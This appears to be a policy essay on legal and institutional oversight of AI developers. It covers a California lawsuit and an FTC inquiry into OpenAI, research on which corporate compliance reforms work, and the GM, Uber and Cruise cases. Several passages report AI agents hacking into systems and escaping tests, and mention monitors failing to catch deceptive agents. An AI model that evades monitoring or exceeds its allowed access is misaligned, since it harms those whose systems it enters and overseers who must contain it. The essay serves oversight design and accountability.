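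Court orders matter more than the money a developer has to pay. Ho suggests that a judge could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. Such an order would cover the testing of unreleased models, which the 2025 memorandum between Bonta and OpenAI does not clearly cover. But an order to monitor agents "adequately" would be too vague to enforce, and one that names a particular technique could be out of date within months. A sensible order might set required results, such as how quickly staff must stop an agent that escapes, and have an outside expert test whether the developer achieves them.

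A recent settlement under the same law suggests that detailed engineering remedies are possible. Hyundai and Kia had sold millions of cars without standard anti-theft devices. They issued a software update, but the states alleged that thieves could easily get around it. In December 2025, Bonta and a coalition of other attorneys general announced that the companies would fit the devices to all future cars sold in the United States and offer owners a free metal lock protector (California Attorney General's Office, *Consumer Protection*, 2025). The settlement still needed court approval. Checking whether an AI developer's monitor catches a deceptive agent is much harder than checking whether a car has the required part, which anyone can see.

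### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He pointed to the company's technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for reporting misbehaviour, and said OpenAI would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office.

The complaint about being singled out has some merit. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they should not have. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. If the practice is common, a rule for the whole industry would be fairer than a judgment against one company.

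Other companies' failures are a weak defence to the claims themselves, because they do not make OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards true. OpenAI also had the most serious known incident and received warnings before it, which is a reasonable basis for suing it first.

As of late November, the latest public step in the case was the filing itself, which Bonta publicised again in his newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. OpenAI will probably next ask the court to dismiss some or all of the claims. The first rulings will then concern whether the law covers such conduct, before any finding on what happened.

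### The FTC inquiry

On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had found any violations.

In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. This is the latest step the agency has confirmed. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to a source quoted by Axios and cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The same source said the FTC planned to question top executives and send demands to other companies later.

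The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case like California's, in which investigators compare what a company promised with what it did. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under its main statute, but it can seek penalties for breaking an order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because it was already under a 2012 order. A first case against an AI developer would therefore most likely end in a consent order, whose main effect might be to expose the developer to penalties if it broke the order later.

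### Where outside control goes wrong

Enforcement can weaken when authorities lose interest or staff. In October 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended its consent order with Citibank early. The order had settled allegations that the bank discriminated against Armenian-American credit card applicants. Bonta's office has a political disagreement with the Trump administration over this, but the early termination still shows that an order depends on an agency's willingness to enforce it. The FTC could face similar pressure. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership than with regulation.

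Several authorities working separately can protect against this, since one may persist when another gives up. Fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. But the same engineers may have to answer the same questions from California, Alabama and the FTC while they are supposed to be fixing the monitoring.

Authorities also make technical mistakes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model behind the attack in July. OpenAI had not released it, so a rule that applies only at release would not have covered the model.

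Perhaps the most awkward drawback is that developers may become less candid. Bonta built his case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including reports that the law probably did not require. Lawyers at other developers may now advise their clients to publish less, or to investigate through counsel so that privilege covers the results.

Aviation has a partial answer in a confidential system, run by NASA, where American pilots can report their mistakes. The FAA generally does not use those reports to punish pilots, although crimes and accidents are excluded. A similar rule could protect an AI developer that promptly reports an agent's escape from a test. The developer would still be fully liable for hiding an escape or ignoring earlier warnings.

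## Evidence on which reforms change conduct

After a scandal, boards and regulators tend to order the same few remedies: a committee, a hotline, a training course or a new senior post. California's courts and the FTC may soon choose among them for OpenAI. Researchers have tested some of these remedies in other industries, where misconduct is common enough to measure, and found that one of the most popular was among the least effective.

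### Why companies adopt reforms that change nothing

Most symbolic reforms are probably sincere. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic explanation of why they change so little. It tries to explain why organisations kept adding departments, policies and procedures even though researchers kept finding that staff ignored many of them.

Meyer and Rowan argue that an organisation has to do its work and also look like a proper organisation to the people who fund, regulate and trust it. A safety department can meet the second need as soon as it opens, whether or not it makes anything safer. But the official rules are too general to fit every case, so following them all closely would get in the way of the work. The organisation therefore lets its daily work differ from its official structure, a practice they call decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals,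 set vague goals and collect little information on results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which try to ignore information on cure rates.

Such an organisation also avoids inspection, because a close look "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Trustees, accrediting bodies and government agencies often avoid inspecting it too, accepting credentials and broad goals at face value because that is easier than checking.

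Decoupling is likely to be most common where results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan give schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units as examples. Safety work at an AI developer is an extreme case, because it is hard to tell whether a company prevented a disaster or was lucky.

Vague laws can make this worse. Lauren Edelman's 1992 article on symbolic structures was about American civil rights law. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains that the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what compliance meant. An employer could open an equal opportunity office and cite it as proof of compliance, whether or not its hiring changed. OpenAI has similar discretion today because nobody has publicly defined which safety and security decisions its board committee must approve.

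American law also rewards the appearance of compliance more directly, by reducing a company's liability in many fields if it can show that it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that this invites opportunism by businesses and by the lawyers and compliance staff who help define what counts as effective. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that many are for show.

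That review is more than twenty years old, and a lack of evidence that programmes work does not prove that they fail. But the incentive Krawiec describes remains. If judges credit a policy as much as a result, a company will usually choose the policy because it is cheaper.

### How an empty structure can gain force

Even when a company opens an office for show, the people it employs there may take the job seriously. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) describes an earlier study by Edelman and Petterson of equal opportunity departments. These departments did not make the workforce more diverse on their own, but they expanded the employer's recruitment programmes, which did increase diversity.

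Courts can weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to follow its written policies. Judges in discrimination cases have often accepted diversity programmes as signs of good faith, which is what worried Krawiec. But opponents can also cite a written policy against the company that adopted it. California's lawsuit, for example, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is perhaps the best AI example of an oversight structure that gained authority over time. There were good reasons to consider it symbolic in its first month, when Altman was a member. He left within months, and the committee's power to halt a release is now part of an agreement with California.

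### Responsibility and training at 708 workplaces

Kalev and colleagues compared seven programmes that American employers use to get more women and black staff into management. Affirmative action plans, full-time diversity staff and diversity committees make a person or group responsible for results. Diversity training and diversity evaluations are meant to reduce managers' bias, and networking and mentoring programmes are meant to reduce isolation.

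Data on the race and sex of managers from 1971 to 2002 came from the reports on staff that employers must file with the federal government every year. The dates when each programme started and stopped came from interviews, mostly with personnel managers. The final sample covered 708 private workplaces, with a median of 25 years of data.

The analysis compared each workplace with itself over time, so a company that had always been unusually diverse could not distort the result. It also allowed for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. For four of the programmes, the table shows the estimated share of managers from each group before and after an employer adopted the programme.

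| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | no change | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Diversity training | no change | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% (could be chance) |

The programmes that assigned responsibility worked best, and training had almost no effect. Even the good results were modest. A committee raised the share of managers who were black women by nearly 30%, which amounts to one more person in a workplace with 250 managers.

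Training helped white women more at workplaces that had also made someone responsible. A board could reasonably order both, but training alone is a poor substitute for assigning responsibility. Yet by 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered training and only 19% had a committee, although a committee requires no extra staff or expensive consultants. This roughly fits Meyer and Rowan's argument, because an employer can easily point to a training course without changing who makes decisions.

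The main weakness is that employers chose their own programmes. A new chief executive might set up a committee and also promote more women, and the committee would then get credit for the chief executive's work. Kalev and colleagues looked for signs of such events two and three years before each programme began, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted that programme. The results held. These checks make the rival explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

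The managers interviewed for the study also had to supply dates from decades earlier, though the pattern held without the data from before 1990. The federal forms put nearly all managers in one category, so the study cannot show whether anyone reached top management.

### Hotlines and lawsuits

A hotline can change conduct only if it works. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by submitting four kinds of invented complaints. According to ProMarket, a fifth of the companies had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. Most companies responded promptly once a report got through.

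The largest study of hotline use, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), analysed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were smaller.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an earlier draft of a study of companies' internal whistleblowing hotlines. An increase in hotline use of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a typical company and one in the top sixth, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% lower settlements. The published version covered more companies, so its figures may differ.

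Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers fix problems before they become expensive. That is plausible, but their evidence is only correlational, and a well-run company may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The draft found that companies with weaker governance were less likely to use their hotlines actively, which fits that alternative too.

The researchers also could not read the text of the reports, so they could not judge how serious each one was. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8% concerned workplace safety. Few, if any, would have resembled a warning that an AI system was evading its monitor. NAVEX Global, which supplied the data, sells hotlines and so had a commercial interest in the result, though the study passed peer review at a leading accounting journal.

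### What a rise in reports means

In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), the researchers Stubben and Welch write that many executive teams told them their goal was zero hotline reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling anyone about the hotline. An increase in reports is harder to interpret.

Suppose staff at an AI developer notice 200 safety problems in a year and report 20% of them, so the company receives 40 reports. If it receives 80 the next year, staff may have become more willing to report, the company may have become more dangerous, or both.

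The company could find out by checking its own activity directly. For example, auditors could pick a tenth of all test runs at random each year, look for problems themselves, and then check which of those problems staff had already reported.

| | Problems staff noticed | Share reported | Reports received | Problems auditors find | Of those, already reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 200 | 20% | 40 | 20 | 4 |
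| This year, if only trust rose | 200 | 40% | 80 | 20 | 8 |
| This year, if only problems rose | 400 | 20% | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| This year, if both rose | 320 | 25% | 80 | 32 | 8 |

The number of reports is the same in all three versions of this year, but the auditors' total differs. Real figures would be harder to interpret, because auditors also find problems that nobody noticed, and with numbers as small as four and eight, part of any change could be luck. An anonymous survey asking employees whether they saw a problem and whether they reported it would help.

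A fall in the share of reports that investigators confirm can be a good or a bad sign. Staff may have begun to report doubtful cases early, which a safety team should want, or investigators may have become more reluctant to confirm anything.

### Monitors and committees of directors

There is much less research on compliance monitors, largely because their reports are usually confidential. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no way of measuring whether its deferred prosecution agreements reduced corporate crime. Single cases can't show whether monitors work either. Boeing breached its three-year agreement without a monitor, but we can't know whether a monitor would have prevented the breach.

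Research on committees of independent directors mostly concerns lawsuits. Minor Myers, a law professor, studied the special committees that decide whether a company should pursue a shareholder's claim against its own directors. He found in 2009 that they fairly often settled the claims or pursued them, although many people had assumed that they always recommend dismissal. This suggests that directors can act against colleagues, but it does not show how the company behaved afterwards.

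Published investigations offer another kind of evidence, because outsiders can compare what the investigators found with what emerged later.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position on the road, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some GM engineers had known of the fault for about a decade. GM hired Anton Valukas to investigate. He was chairman of Jenner & Block, a law firm with long-standing ties to the company. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses, and in June GM published the team's report of more than 300 pages, with some redactions.

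Valukas traced much of the delay to an early mistake. Engineers had classified stalling as an inconvenience to the customer rather than a safety defect, so nobody treated it as urgent. The problem then passed through one committee after another. Staff told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing, and the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at someone else. Some had taken no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

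Kalev and colleagues found that diversity committees worked well. GM's committees probably did worse because each handled part of a problem that none of them was responsible for solving, whereas a diversity committee had one goal and a figure to check every year.

GM dismissed 15 people and disciplined five. It appointed a head of global vehicle safety, hired more safety investigators and started a programme that encouraged staff to report dangers. That year it recalled about 30 million vehicles worldwide, almost certainly because it had become quicker to look for defects and admit them. Recalls, like reports, can also rise because the underlying problem has got worse, but many of these vehicles had been on the road for years.

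GM had to answer to outsiders for its safety work. Its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, fined it $35 million and required regular reports on that work. In September 2015 GM entered a deferred prosecution agreement, paid $900 million and accepted a monitor for three years. A judge dismissed the charges in 2018. Neither GM nor the prosecutors appear to have published the monitor's reports, so the public knows that he finished his work but knows little about what he found.

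When Valukas issued his report, GM had linked 13 deaths to the switch. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths, though it used a looser standard of proof than a court would. Emails that became public after the report, in November 2014, showed that GM had ordered half a million replacement switches about two months before it told the regulator about the defect.

Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said that Valukas had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts. In the 2015 agreement, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to the regulator from the spring of 2012 and had misled consumers. Both statements can be true, because a company can fail to disclose a defect without a conspiracy, but Barra's statement would not have led a reader to expect GM's admission. The published report explained how the company worked far better than it explained what individuals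 intended.

### Uber and the breach nobody mentioned

In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer at Uber, wrote that her manager had propositioned her. She said personnel staff had protected him and told her it was his first offence, but she later met other women who had reported him. Uber's board hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and Tammy Albarrán, both of the law firm Covington & Burling. They interviewed more than 200 people.

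That June, Uber published Holder's 13 pages of recommendations but not his findings. The board adopted all 47 recommendations, which included taking some responsibilities away from Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, appointing an independent chair, linking executives' pay to ethical conduct and improving the complaints process for staff. A separate inquiry by the law firm Perkins Coie into 215 complaints had already led to 20 dismissals. Kalanick resigned within days of the publication, under pressure from investors.

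Outsiders could confirm the resignation and the new appointments, but a check on how Uber handled harassment came later. In December 2019 Uber settled with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. It agreed to pay $4.4 million and to build a system that identifies employees with more than one harassment complaint against them and managers who are slow to respond. A former member of the commission would monitor the company for three years. The system directly addressed Fowler's complaint, because a record of earlier complaints makes it harder for a personnel officer to call a repeat offence a first one.

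Throughout Holder's investigation, Uber was also hiding a data breach. In late 2016 hackers had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers. The chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Kalanick knew about the breach, but the company did not tell the FTC, which was investigating its security at the time.

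Holder's mandate covered harassment, discrimination and retaliation, so his team had no particular reason to ask about hackers. The breach came out only because the board ordered a separate inquiry into the security team. Dara Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive, disclosed the breach in November 2017. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states, and in 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony.

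Holder's team might not have uncovered this even with a broader mandate, since people who had falsified an agreement could presumably have lied in an interview. But the team could have asked each senior executive to state in writing whether the company was withholding anything from a regulator. Asking would have taken little effort, and a false answer would have left a record.

### How much carries over to AI developers

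Both companies later had a serious safety failure with self-driving cars, which run on AI. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal crash investigators blamed the operator's inattention and also criticised the safety culture of Uber's self-driving unit, which had no manager responsible for assessing and reducing safety risks. By the time of the crash, Uber had spent nine months carrying out Holder's recommendations, but those dealt with how people treated one another at work.

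GM's later failure was at Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. In October 2023 another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next day, but the company did not plainly tell its regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated and published a detailed report. It found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but its evidence did not establish that staff had meant to mislead regulators. Ten months after the report, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

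In both GM cases, a law firm working for the company took a more lenient view of the concealment than prosecutors did, and the company later accepted the prosecutors' view. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a reader of the next such report from an AI developer could reasonably trust its account of who received which message and be more cautious about its account of motives.

The research on responsibility probably applies fairly well to AI developers. People facing a deadline tend to neglect a goal that nobody is responsible for, whether they work in an AI laboratory or an insurance company. But the size of the effect does not carry over, because promoting managers has little in common with containing AI agents.

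Such a study would also be very hard to repeat for AI. Kalev and colleagues had hundreds of workplaces, decades of data and an annual form that employers had to file. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and nobody has agreed what to count, as the dispute over how often OpenAI lost control of its agents shows.

This problem is worse when harms are rare. Suppose that ten developers each have a 10% chance of a serious incident in any year, and that a reform halves that chance. Over five years, there would be an average of five incidents without the reform and 2.5 with it. But even without the reform, there is about a one in nine chance of two or fewer incidents, so a good result could easily be luck, though companies would be tempted to credit their own committees.

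Researchers would do better to measure something that happens often. They could measure how long staff take to stop a run after an alert. In September 2026, OpenAI took far longer to do this than its own plan allowed. They could also measure the share of planted misbehaviour that a monitoring system catches, which METR and Redwood have begun to test at OpenAI.

Soltes's method would transfer most directly to AI developers. With the board's permission, an outside assessor could send an invented warning about a test through the normal channels, without telling the staff who handle it, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the test. Staff might learn to spot the drills, and the assessor would have to step in before anyone halted expensive work unnecessarily. But drills would take few resources, and one in May 2026 might have exposed the weakness in OpenAI's incident response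 before the real alert that June.
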